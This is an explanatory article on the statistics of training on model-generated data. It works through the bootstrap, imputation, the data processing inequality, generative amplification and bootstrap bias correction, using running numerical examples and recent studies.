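# Training on model outputs: what the theory of resampling, imputation and data augmentation says

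## What does it mean to train on a model's outputs?

Training on model outputs means fitting a model to data that another model, or an earlier version of the same model, produced. The data may be whole invented records, labels for real inputs, or text. Statisticians have drawn data from fitted models for decades, mostly to measure how uncertain an estimate is or to fill gaps in a survey. Developers of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage, now do it instead to build better models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For this work the developers generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by having a model rephrase web text.

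### The common set-up

A real-world process with an unknown probability distribution $P$ produces real data. Someone fits a generator, either to those data or to something else, and samples synthetic data from it. An analyst then fits a learner to the synthetic data, alone or together with the real data. The learner can be a large neural network or a single formula such as an average. People judge the learner on some quantity or skill, called the target.

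Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, write $Q$ for the distribution of the synthetic records and $P_T$ for the population that the analyst cares about. If the generator were perfect and the population never changed, both would equal $P$, the distribution of the real records. But $Q$ differs from $P$ because the generator was trained on limited data or is misspecified, and $P_T$ differs from $P$ when, for example, one hospital's records are used to train a tool for another hospital's patients.

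In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, a study from the AI company Hugging Face, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, to rewrite web pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational quality. One prompt asked it to turn each page into a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch on about 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores over 12 benchmarks. The mixture with word problems scored 15.31, against 11.82 for the original pages alone. One of the benchmarks consists of mathematical word problems, so some of that gain may come from practice in the format, but rewriting the pages as lists of frequently asked questions also raised the score, to 14.45. Gemma had been trained on far more text than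 the pages it rewrote.

How good a synthetic dataset looks depends on what is tested. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a training corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles that contains no real text. Its makers report that a 600-million-parameter model trained only on web data gave no valid answers, and that even after further training it stayed well behind a matching model trained on SYNTH. On Niklaus and colleagues' own benchmarks, SYNTH averaged 10.03, below ordinary web pages. The two results don't contradict each other, because the two groups tested different things.

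In the other common arrangement, the inputs are real and the model supplies the answers. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) has a strong model solve mathematics problems with known whole-number answers by writing and running computer code. It keeps a solution only if the answer is correct, every piece of code runs without error, and the solution follows two rules about format. It then fine-tunes (trains further) two smaller models, of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the 12,200 remaining solutions. The check against known answers is a simple example of a verifier, which is a test, program, person or model that accepts, rejects or scores outputs. This check also adds information that did not come from the model that wrote the solutions.

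### Some statistics, with a running example

To judge whether synthetic data helped, we need a measure of how good a learner is, and we can define one using a very simple learner. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the mean $\mu$ of a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose standard deviation is known to be 10. The true mean is 50, but the analyst doesn't know this. The analyst has 100 independent observations, which average 50.8.

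An **estimator** is a rule that turns a dataset into a guess, here the sample mean, $\bar{x}$. Estimates are functions of the data (Shalizi, 2024, *The Bootstrap*), so they are random too, and another 100 observations would have given a different average. The **variance** of an estimator measures its spread over such repeated samples. For the sample mean it equals $10^2/100 = 1$, and its square root, the standard error, is also 1, so an estimate of 50.8 misses the true mean by an ordinary amount.

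**Bias** is the average error over the same repetitions. The sample mean has no bias. But if the analyst did not know the variance and estimated it by the observations' average squared distance from $\bar{x}$, the estimate would average 99 instead of the true 100, because the observations are always a little closer to their own mean $\bar{x}$ than to $\mu$.

**Mean squared error** puts the two kinds of error together:

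$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Accepting some bias can lower the mean squared error. Suppose last year's figure was 48 and the analyst reports $0.9\,\bar{x} + 0.1 \times 48$. The bias is $0.1 \times (48-50) = -0.2$ and the variance falls to 0.81, so the mean squared error is 0.85, compared with 1 for the plain average. If last year's figure had been 30, the bias would have been $-2$ and the mean squared error 4.81.

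These numbers convert into an **effective sample size**, the number of real observations that would give an equally precise estimate. The average of $n$ real observations has a mean squared error of $100/n$, so the good hint makes 100 observations equivalent to about 118, and the bad one makes them equivalent to about 21.

**Maximum likelihood**, the most common method for constructing an estimator, chooses the parameter value under which the observed data would have been most probable. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10, the probability of that result is proportional to $p^7(1-p)^3$, which peaks at $p = 0.7$. For the mean of a normal distribution, the method gives the sample mean $\bar{x}$. Language models learn in much the same way, and when one model learns from another, the first model's outputs take the place of the observations. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026)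 describes the usual procedure: sample several solutions to each problem from the first model, filter or edit them, then adjust the second model to make the resulting text as probable as possible, token by token.

**Fisher information** measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around a parameter value. Each observation in the running example contributes $1/10^2 = 0.01$, so 100 of them contribute 1. Under standard conditions, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below one divided by the information. The sample mean reaches that bound, so no other unbiased estimator based on these 100 numbers can have a lower variance.

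A **confidence interval** is a range that a rule attaches to an estimate, and its **coverage** is the share of repeated datasets in which the range contains the true value. The usual 95 percent rule gives $50.8 \pm 1.96$, or 48.84 to 52.76. If the analyst pastes three extra copies of every observation into the file and forgets doing so, the average is still 50.8, but the formula now uses 400 rows. This halves the standard error and shrinks the interval to $50.8 \pm 0.98$. Coverage drops to about 67 percent because the effective sample size is still 100.

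Finally, a model family is **misspecified** if it does not contain the true distribution. For example, if waiting times follow an exponential distribution (many short waits, a few very long ones) with a mean of 10 minutes, the best-fitting normal distribution has mean 10 and standard deviation 10, and about 16 percent of the waiting times it generates are negative. Fitting the model to more real data does not fix this. The harm again depends on the target. A learner that uses this generator to estimate the average wait gets the right answer, but one that estimates the share of waits under a minute gets 18 percent, when the true share is under 10 percent. Abdel-Azim and colleagues consider generative models to be frequently misspecified in practice.

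### What people first generated data for

Bradley Efron wanted to know how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample when only one sample exists. In *Bootstrap Methods*, Efron (1979) drew new datasets from the observed values. He added in a late remark that one could also fit a distribution by maximum likelihood and draw from that, which is the parametric bootstrap. Neither method was meant to improve the estimate. In *Computer-Intensive Methods in Statistics*, Diaconis and Efron (1983) took 15 law schools whose average grades and average test scores had a correlation of 0.776. They resampled the schools 1,000 times and put the typical error of the correlation at about 0.127, but their estimate stayed at 0.776. They remarked that they could have improved it if they had had more real data.

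Multiple imputation deals with survey questions that people leave blank. In the method Donald Rubin set out in a 1987 book, the imputer fills each blank several times with random draws from a model. The analyst then repeats the analysis on every completed dataset and combines the results by simple rules. Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026) write in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* that the purpose was to make it relatively easy to evaluate how accurate estimates from filled-in data are.

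The term "synthetic data" came out of that work, and the original aim was to protect privacy. In 1993 Rubin suggested that statistical agencies treat everyone outside a survey's sample as missing, impute their answers, and publish samples of these imputed people, so that the file need not contain any real respondent's answers. In the same journal issue, Roderick Little proposed that agencies replace only the sensitive values. Reiter recalls in *Synthetic Data* that few people expected agencies to adopt the idea. But in 1997 the US Federal Reserve Board used synthetic values to replace monetary values that posed a disclosure risk in its Survey of Consumer Finances, and in 2007 the Census Bureau released a file in which almost all of more than 600 variables were synthetic.

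Liew, Choi and Liew had already published a related method in 1985. As *30 Years of Synthetic Data* (Drechsler and Haensch, 2024) describes it, the method estimates the distribution of each variable separately, draws new values from it, and assigns them in the rank order of the originals. If the real incomes are 20, 55 and 31 thousand and the draws are 60, 24 and 29, the agency releases 24, 60 and 29. Keeping the ranks preserves much of the relationship between income and the other variables in the file. Choi's thesis, *Inference control in statistical databases* (1983), had earlier presented such a technique as a way to distort confidential data while keeping its statistical properties in large samples.

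The word "synthetic" has since spread well beyond privacy. Turner and colleagues, writing for Statistics Netherlands, would reserve it for individual records generated by a model estimated on real individual records. They would call data drawn from published averages and expert knowledge "simulated", and a survey with a few blanks filled in "imputed". The distinction matters to an agency because a model estimated on individual records can leak them. Machine-learning researchers use "synthetic" more loosely, for any record, label or text that a generator produces.

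Data augmentation adds transformed, invented or generated examples to a training set that is too small or unbalanced. SMOTE, a standard method for datasets with a rare class, builds new examples of that class at points between neighbouring real ones. The analyst keeps the real data and adds to it, whereas the user of a privacy-protected file never sees the originals. Some augmentation is meant to improve the learner, and some only supplies extra cases for choosing or testing models.

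In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. Engineers devised it to transfer the abilities of a large model to a smaller one that costs less to run. The teacher is the generator and the student is the learner, as in the example of the mathematics problems.

Only distillation and some augmentation, then, are meant to improve a learner by giving it more examples. The bootstrap and multiple imputation were meant to represent uncertainty accurately. Synthetic records were meant for sharing data. Drechsler and Haensch describe the aim as getting approximately the same answer from an analysis of the synthetic file as from the original, so by that standard the synthetic file can at best match the original.

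Developers who train on model outputs today hope to do better than they would with real data alone, but they can also do worse. Abdel-Azim and colleagues point to model collapse, in which repeated training on model outputs makes a model less accurate or less diverse. The running example contains a small version of the same problem. The analyst could fit a normal distribution to the 100 observations, draw 900 more values from it, and average all 1,000. Would that average tend to be closer to 50 than the average of the original 100? More generally, when does a generator's output bring a learner nearer to its target than the real data alone would, and when does it only repeat or enlarge the generator's errors?

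## Can data drawn from a fitted model contain anything its training data did not?

The 900 extra draws would not bring the analyst's average closer to 50. On average they would push it slightly further away. The generator is a normal distribution centred on $\bar{x}$, the average of the $n$ real observations, because the analyst doesn't know the true mean. The average of $m$ draws from it therefore equals $\bar{x}$ plus some fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single observation. An analyst who keeps only the draws has an estimate with variance

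$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

If the analyst pools the draws with the real data, they make up a fraction $m/(n+m)$ of the file. The fresh noise shrinks by that factor, and the variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{m}{(n+m)^2}\right).$$

For any $m$, both exceed $\sigma^2/n$, the variance of the real average. The table gives the numbers for $\sigma = 10$. Its last column gives the coverage of the usual 95 percent interval if the analyst treats every row as a real observation.

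| Data in the average | Variance | Effective sample size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 1.00 | 100 | 95% |
| 100 real, 100 synthetic | 1.25 | 80 | 78% |
| 100 real, 900 synthetic | 1.09 | 92 | 45% |
| 100 synthetic | 2.00 | 50 | 83% |
| 900 synthetic | 1.11 | 90 | 46% |

Pooling adds the most error to the estimate when there are as many draws as real observations. With more draws, the added noise averages out and the estimate moves back towards $\bar{x}$, which it would reach with an unlimited number of draws. But the interval keeps getting less reliable as draws are added, because the formula counts 1,000 pooled rows as 1,000 real observations.

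Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, tested this on census records. They treated 45,222 records as the whole population, repeatedly sampled 5,000 of them, and generated 5,000 synthetic records from each sample. With Synthpop, a conventional statistical package, the usual confidence interval for mean age contained the population mean in 83.5 percent of 200 runs, almost exactly the figure in the table. Multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt{1+m/n}$, the correction implied by the formula for synthetic data alone, raised coverage to 95 percent. With CTGAN, a neural-network generator run at its default settings, coverage was 12 percent, and the correction raised it only to 13. The formula assumes that the generator adds nothing to the sampling error of its training data, but CTGAN's estimates varied far more from run to run than that assumption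 allows.

### The data processing inequality

The result for averages is one case of a general theorem. Write $X$ for the truth, $D$ for the data, and $Z$ for anything made from the data, such as a fitted model, a sample from that model, or a second model trained on the sample. If $Z$ depends on the truth only through the data, the three form a chain, $X \to D \to Z$. The **mutual information** $I(X;D)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ on average. For any such chain, the **data processing inequality** holds:

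$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D).$$

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about which type it is, and one real flip removes 0.53 bits. Now suppose a generator assumes the coin is the type this flip suggests and simulates one flip of that type. The simulated flip indicates the right type 82 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the real flip, and provides 0.32 bits of information. A thousand simulated flips would make it almost certain which type the generator assumed, and therefore how the real coin landed. They would recover the 0.53 bits from the real flip, but further simulation could not add any more information about the coin.

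Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. By the chain rule for mutual information, one can add up what $D$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $X$ by starting with either of them, and the total is the same:

$$I(X;Z) + I(X;D \mid Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z \mid D).$$

The term $I(X;Z \mid D)$ is the information $Z$ adds about the truth, $X$, once $D$ is known. It equals zero because $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $D$. Hence $I(X;Z) = I(X;D) - I(X;D \mid Z)$, and since mutual information is never negative, $I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$.

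Random sampling does not get around this limit. A language model can produce sentences that appear nowhere in its training data, but a new sentence need not add information about the truth. Let $R$ stand for all the random numbers used in training and sampling, so that $Z = f(D,R)$. These numbers are generated independently of the data and the process under study, so $I(X;D,R) = I(X;D)$. Applying the inequality to the chain $X \to (D,R) \to Z$ then gives the same limit as before, $I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$. In the coin example, the randomness of the simulated flip reduced the information.

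### What this means for estimates

Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove a counterpart for Fisher information. Let $\theta$ be the unknown parameter. The probability of the real and synthetic data together is a product:

$$p_\theta(\text{real}) \times q(\text{synthetic} \mid \text{real}).$$

Only the first factor contains $\theta$. Fisher information depends on how the logarithm of this probability changes with $\theta$, so the second factor drops out, and the combined file contains exactly as much information about $\theta$ as the real data. The synthetic data alone contain at most that much, and none if the generator ignores its training data.

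Someone who has never seen the real records but knows that the generator is a normal distribution with mean 50.8 and standard deviation 10 can simulate as many draws as they like without learning anything more about $\mu$. Dale and colleagues point out that the recipient of a synthetic file needs to know how many real observations lie behind it. A million rows could come from a generator fitted to 50 people.

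Together with the lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators, this implies that no unbiased estimator can have a variance below the bound for the real data, however many synthetic samples it uses. In the running example, that bound is 1. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (Huang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) states the general result as a lemma.

An estimate from the draws alone can be much worse than the original estimate, as the variance of 2 in the table shows. *One Step to Efficient Synthetic Data* (Awan and Cai, 2020) proves that this doubling holds generally for **efficient** estimators, whose variance reaches the Fisher information bound in large samples. If we fit a correctly specified model with such an estimator, draw a synthetic sample of the original size, and apply the same estimator to the draws, then under standard conditions the new estimate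 has twice the large-sample variance of the original. This happens because the sampling error of the draws adds to the sampling error of the real data. More real data reduce both errors but leave the ratio at two.

Awan and Cai also prove that synthetic datasets of this kind remain distinguishable from real ones, however large they are. In a simulation with the Burr distribution, a model for incomes, they compared samples with the true distribution using a test that wrongly rejects about 5 percent of genuine samples. The test rejected about 15 percent of the synthetic samples, whether they contained 100 values or 10,000.

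Their remedy takes one extra step. Suppose a statistical agency wants to release 100 synthetic values in place of the confidential ones. It draws them from the normal distribution with mean 50.8, and they happen to average 51.5, which is 0.7 too high. The agency lowers the generator's mean by 0.7, to 50.1, and draws again with the same random seed. The random deviations are the same as before, so the new values average exactly 50.8. In general, the agency sets the generator's parameter to

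$$\theta^* = 2\hat\theta_{\text{real}} - \hat\theta_{\text{draws}}.$$

For more complicated models the match is approximate, but the mismatch becomes negligible compared with the sampling error as the dataset grows. The test rejected about 5 percent of the samples that Awan and Cai made this way. With this remedy, someone who receives the agency's file has an effective sample size of 100 instead of 50. The remedy stops the draws from losing information about the parameter, but it cannot add information that the real data did not hold.

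### Signals from outside

All of this assumes that nothing but the data $D$ connects the truth to the model. Li and colleagues consider pipelines that also use an **external signal** $S$, which is anything that shapes the synthetic data and carries information about the target that the training data lacks. The model then depends on the truth through $D$ and $S$ together, and the inequality becomes

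$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D).$$

So the model can contain more information about the truth than $D$ does only if $I(X;S \mid D)$ is positive. In the coin example, $S$ could be a second flip of the real coin, which would add 0.21 bits and raise the limit to 0.74 bits.

Random sampling is still useful here because it supplies varied candidates for the signal to filter. The developers of the mathematics solver, for example, kept only the solutions that reached the known answer. But the signal must not change as the model changes. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that they trained repeatedly on its own verdicts, without any fixed criteria. It accepted fewer of the same responses each time and ended up rejecting nearly all of them.

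Whether a signal counts as external also depends on which model's training data $D$ stands for. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a new model on pages that Gemma had rewritten, Gemma's much larger training set was an outside source for the new model. If Google had trained Gemma on those rewritten pages, they would have added nothing that Gemma's training data did not already contain.

Li and colleagues' inequality limits how much information about the truth a model can contain. Their claim that synthetic data improve a model only if there is an external signal goes further than the inequality supports. A model rarely captures everything in its training data, so it may have room to improve without such a signal.

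Some verifiers, such as proof checkers, apply fixed rules of logic. Someone with those rules and unlimited computing time could work out every verdict in advance, so for that person the verdicts have $I(X;S \mid D) = 0$. Yet Li and colleagues themselves count formal proof among the areas where training on checked outputs has worked best. Mutual information doesn't measure the computation needed to get from the rules to a verdict, and for a real learner that computation can be most of the problem.

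### Learners with limited computation

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that does take this work into account. One motivating case is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, but the trained network takes up megabytes and plays better than any human. An observer with unlimited computation could work out everything that AlphaZero learned from the rules alone.

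Their definition considers every computer program $M$ that can assign probabilities to possible datasets, and sample from them, within a time limit $T$. Among these it picks the program that minimises

$$|M| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{M(D)}\right],$$

where $|M|$ is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. The length of the winning program is the **epiplexity** of the data, meaning the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can find in them. The second term is the **time-bounded entropy**, the part that still looks random to that observer. A long series of fair coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program describes it as well as any other. The sequence 010101... has little of either.

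Computation can create information for an observer with limited time. A pseudorandom number generator expands a short seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from true randomness. Assuming such generators exist, as cryptographers do, Finzi and colleagues prove that for a fast observer the string has nearly as much entropy as a truly random one, although an observer with unlimited time would find only as much entropy as the seed contains. But the added entropy is unpredictability, which is no use to a learner. Their theory is much weaker on structure, which they measure with a quantity called epiplexity. They prove that datasets exist whose epiplexity grows at least with the logarithm of their size, and the evidence for larger amounts is experimental.

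Researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, because nobody can search through all programs. A simple method uses the learning curve, which plots the network's prediction error during training. The area between this curve and its final level is roughly the number of bits the network has absorbed. A stricter method needs two to ten times as much computation and usually gives lower figures, but it tends to rank datasets in a similar order.

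One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained a language model to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 updates. The model learned the task almost immediately under update rule 15, made no progress under rule 30, and improved slowly but steadily under rule 54, so only rule 54 produced data with high epiplexity. The three generating programs are almost identical in length and running time. Some very short programs, but not all, can therefore produce data from which a network learns a great deal.

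In another experiment, the researchers trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves before the final position, and the other gave the final position first. Both formats have the same content and the same ordinary information, but working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the position-first format had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the models trained on that format were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage, but about equally good at chess puzzles.

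Epiplexity also depends on how much computation the learner has. For rule 54, Finzi and colleagues trained a second kind of model that wrote out the intermediate rows one by one. With little computation, it did worse than a model that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain amount of computation, it abruptly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule step by step, and the measured epiplexity fell. Models with less computation had needed a longer description of the patterns the rule produces, because they could not do enough computation to simulate the rule.

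Finzi and colleagues state that learnable structure need not make a model more accurate on a particular target. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, regardless of whether that structure is relevant or even correct. A generator that wrote French with wrong but perfectly regular verb endings would produce very learnable text, and a model trained on it would get worse at French. The analyst with 100 observations gains nothing this way either, because an average is easy to compute and there is no structure that only difficult computation would reveal.

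### Making better use of the same data

Synthetic data can also help when the original estimate was inefficient. Suppose the analyst wants to estimate the share of the population above 60, which is in fact 15.9 percent. Counting how many of the 100 observations exceed 60 gives an estimate with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the analyst instead draws a million values from the fitted normal distribution and counts those, the standard error is 2.4 points. A simple count would need about 228 real observations to match that precision.

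The million draws contain no new information about the population. The simple count used only whether each observation was above 60, not how far above or below. The fitted model uses the actual values and the assumption that the population is normal with a standard deviation of 10. The analyst could have skipped the simulation and calculated the share above 60 from the fitted curve. With only 100 draws, the estimate is worse than the simple count, because the random error from the draws outweighs the gain from using the model. It takes about 180 draws to match the simple count's accuracy.

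Particle physicists call this effect amplification, and *GANplifying Event Samples* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated it in simple examples. The textbook *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) gives an example with 100 training points. Fitting a function of the right form to them was equivalent to having about 500 points. A generative adversarial network, which is not given an explicit functional form, gained less. Its first 100 outputs were equivalent to 100 real points, 1,000 outputs were equivalent to 200, and no number of outputs was equivalent to as many as 300. The textbook attributes the gain to an implicit assumption that the true distribution is smooth.

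Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) measure the effect in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* by finding how many real observations would give the same error as an infinitely large generated dataset. Dividing that number by the size of the training set gives the amplification factor, which is about 2.3 for the share above 60. Outside such toy cases, nobody knows the true distribution, so physicists have to infer the factor from how the error changes with the number of samples, as *Forecasting Generative Amplification* (2025) explains.

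Huang and colleagues found an effect of similar size in chemistry. They trained a diffusion model, a type of neural network common in image generation, on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion. Its outputs gave estimates about as accurate as 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of direct simulation, and after that more outputs made no difference. They explain the plateau by splitting the mean squared error into three parts:

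$$\text{error} = \text{sampling} + \text{training} + \text{bias}^2.$$

The sampling variance comes from the finite number of draws, and more draws remove it. The training variance arises because the fitted generator would have come out differently with other training data. More draws change neither the training variance nor the bias. All the training runs behind the estimate used the same 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation, so the gain might be larger or smaller with a different stretch.

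Huang and colleagues conclude that any such gain must come from the generator smoothing the data, which adds a little bias but reduces variance. This is true only if the original estimate already reached the Fisher information bound. The simple count of observations above 60 did not reach it, and the fitted model's estimate is more accurate with almost no bias.

The gain depends on the assumption being right. A million draws from the normal model of waiting times would reproduce the model's share of waits under a minute very precisely, but that share is nearly twice the true share.

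### Where a gain can come from

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) proves that if a method must keep its error below a set level for every conceivable source of synthetic data, then some method that ignores the synthetic data does at least as well. An analyst who hopes to gain therefore needs some reason to trust the particular source. There are five possible sources of gain:

- Partly observed records. If a survey respondent gives their age and education but not their income, an analyst who drops the record loses real information. Filling in the income with draws from a model lets the analyst keep the rest.
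- Prior knowledge. Dale and colleagues give the example of rotating training photographs by 90 degrees, which builds in the knowledge that an object remains the same object when it is turned.
- Another model's data. A generator trained on a larger or different dataset can pass on information that the learner's own data lack.
- A verifier. Its verdicts may contain new information, or they may supply the results of computation that the learner could not have done itself.
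- Better use of the same data. A generator can smooth out noise, exploit details that a cruder estimate ignores, or put existing information into a form that a learner with limited computation can absorb.

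## What does the parametric bootstrap gain from simulated data?

In the parametric bootstrap, an analyst also draws data from a fitted model, but uses the draws to see how far an estimator tends to miss the right answer. The analyst knows the right answer for these draws, having chosen the model that produced them. The analyst never counts the draws as extra observations, because doing so would only make the estimate less precise.

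Take the normal population of the running example, whose standard deviation of 10 means a variance of 100. This time the analyst has only 10 observations and knows neither the mean nor the variance. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance by the average squared distance from the sample mean. Suppose that comes to 90. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Fit the model, here a normal distribution with the sample mean and a variance of 90.
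2. Draw a new dataset of 10 values from it, and do this many times, say 10,000.
3. Apply the same estimator to each simulated dataset.
4. Compare the 10,000 refitted estimates with 90, the value that generated them.

The refitted estimates average 81 and have a standard deviation of about 38. This standard deviation estimates the standard error of the original estimate, which is actually about 42. The drop from 90 to 81 estimates the bias, which is actually a drop from 100 to 90. Each simulated dataset must have 10 values, like the real one, because larger datasets would show how the estimator behaves with more data than the analyst has.

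Simulated data, like any draws from a fitted model, add no information about the population. The fitted normal model, with its variance of 90, already determines the distribution of the refitted estimates, and the simulation only computes it. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, describes the bootstrap as a way to substitute computation for mathematical analysis.

Knowing how the estimator behaves still helps the analyst build a confidence interval. In 95 percent of the simulated datasets, the refitted variance lies between 0.27 and 1.90 times the variance that generated it. These ratios are the same for every normal population, so the analyst can apply them to the real estimate of 90. The true variance should lie between 90/1.90 and 90/0.27, or 47 and 333, and intervals built this way have exactly 95 percent coverage. The usual large-sample formula gives 90 ± 79, and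 its coverage with 10 observations is only about 80 percent. Horowitz reports that such improvements over large-sample formulas can be very large.

### When the simulation can be trusted

The parametric bootstrap replaces the unknown parameter $\theta_0$ with its estimate $\hat\theta$. When the true parameter is $\theta$, the estimator's error in samples of size $n$ has distribution $G_n(\cdot,\theta)$. The analyst wants $G_n(\cdot,\theta_0)$ but computes $G_n(\cdot,\hat\theta)$. The bootstrap is **consistent** if their difference goes to zero as the sample grows.

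This requires that the model family contain the true distribution and that $\hat\theta$ approach $\theta_0$. The error distribution $G_n$ must also change smoothly with the parameter, so that a small mistake in $\theta$ causes only a small mistake in $G_n$. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) adds that this smoothness must hold uniformly in $n$. Otherwise $G_n$ could become more sensitive to $\theta$ as fast as the estimate improves.

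The analyst also has to measure the simulated deviations from the mean used to simulate the data. Suppose someone whose sample averages 50.8 wants to test whether the population mean is 50. They can simulate from a mean of 50 and measure deviations from 50, or simulate from 50.8 and measure from 50.8, but simulating from 50.8 and measuring from 50 does not work. Derumigny, Galanis and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping not under the null?*, prove that the first two kinds of scheme are valid in large samples and equally good at detecting small departures from the hypothesis.

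The best-known failure of the version that redraws observed values involves the maximum of a sample, and the parametric bootstrap avoids it. If buses leave every $\theta$ minutes and passengers arrive at random, waits are uniform between 0 and $\theta$, and the maximum likelihood estimate of $\theta$ is the longest wait observed. As Horowitz explains, a resampled dataset has the same maximum as the original about 63 percent of the time in large samples, whereas the original estimate never exactly equals $\theta$. The parametric bootstrap instead draws new waits uniformly between 0 and the estimated $\theta$. The percentage by which the longest wait falls short of the upper limit has the same distribution whatever that limit is, so the simulation reproduces the estimate's relative error.

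The parametric version fails when the parameter lies at the edge of its allowed range, a case that *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) works through. Suppose an analyst knows that a mean cannot be negative and therefore reports zero whenever the sample average is below zero. If the true mean is zero, this estimate is right half the time and too high otherwise, and its standard deviation is 0.58 times that of the plain average. Now suppose the sample average is one standard error above zero. The bootstrap then simulates data from a model with a positive mean, and many of the simulated estimates fall below that mean, whereas the real estimate cannot fall below the true mean of zero. As a result, the bootstrap gives a standard deviation of 0.87 times that of the plain average instead of 0.58. More data do not help, because a sample average one standard error above zero is equally likely at any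 sample size. *An accurate percentile method for parametric inference based on asymptotically biased estimators* (2024) offers a modified procedure, the implicit bootstrap, whose intervals have at least their stated coverage in this example.

Models with many parameters cause a different problem. *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) considers regressions in which the number of parameters is a substantial fraction of the number of observations. The fitted model then has stronger effects than the real population, which makes maximum likelihood more biased and more variable in the simulations than in real data. In some simulated datasets, the estimate may not exist.

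Bootstrap hypothesis tests can go wrong even when the model is correct and modest in size. Awan and Cai cite a result that if the average of the test statistic depends on the unknown parameter, the p-values tend to be too large, so the test misses real effects.

### What a wrong model does

In a misspecified family no parameter value is true, but maximum likelihood still estimates the one that fits best. Hjort (1991), in *On inference in parametric survival data models*, calls this the "least false" value and argues that it is often worth estimating. However, the parametric bootstrap gives the wrong uncertainty for that estimate.

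Suppose waits average 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 20, and an analyst fits an exponential distribution, in which the two are always equal. With 100 waits, the estimated rate comes out near 0.1 per minute, which is a correct description of the average. Data simulated from the fitted exponential vary too little, so the bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.01. Hjort's formula for the real one is

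$$\frac{\sigma\,\theta_0^2}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{20 \times 0.1^2}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.02.$$

A nominal 95 percent interval therefore covers the true value only about 67 percent of the time. If the waits had a standard deviation of 5 instead, the bootstrap's standard error would be twice the real one.

Redrawing the observed waits gives the right answer in large samples whether or not the exponential model holds, but the results are noisier. Hjort calculates that when the model is correct, the variance estimate from redrawn data is twice as variable as the one from the parametric bootstrap. The parametric bootstrap gets its extra stability from assuming the model, so it loses that stability when the model is wrong.

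### Using the draws to correct an estimate

So far the simulations have left the estimate at 90. But they also showed that the estimator comes out too low, and the analyst can use that. In the simulated world the bias is $\overline{\theta^*} - \hat\theta$, where $\overline{\theta^*}$ is the average of the refitted estimates. Subtracting it from the original estimate gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\theta - (\overline{\theta^*} - \hat\theta) = 2\hat\theta - \overline{\theta^*}.$$

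With 10 observations, maximum likelihood gives on average 0.90 of the true variance. Refitting on simulated data multiplies by 0.90 again, which gives 0.81. The corrected estimate averages $2 \times 0.90 - 0.81 = 0.99$ of the true value. For general $n$ the factor is

$$2\left(1-\frac1n\right)-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^2 = 1-\frac{1}{n^2},$$

so the relative bias falls from $1/n$ to $1/n^2$. A small bias remains because the bootstrap measures the bias at the estimated variance, which is itself too low. The analyst can simulate again from the corrected model and adjust once more, which brings the factor to 0.999.

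A learner trained on small simulated datasets would move from 90 to 81 on average, further from the truth. The correction moves the estimate up by the same amount instead. The two uses of the draws have different merits, and the table compares both with plain maximum likelihood. The last column measures the error of the whole fitted curve as the number of extra bits needed to record a new real observation with that curve instead of the true one.

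| Estimate of the variance | Average | Mean squared error | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the refits | 81 | 1,819 | 0.30 |
| Maximum likelihood | 90 | 1,900 | 0.25 |
| Corrected | 99 | 2,179 | 0.22 |

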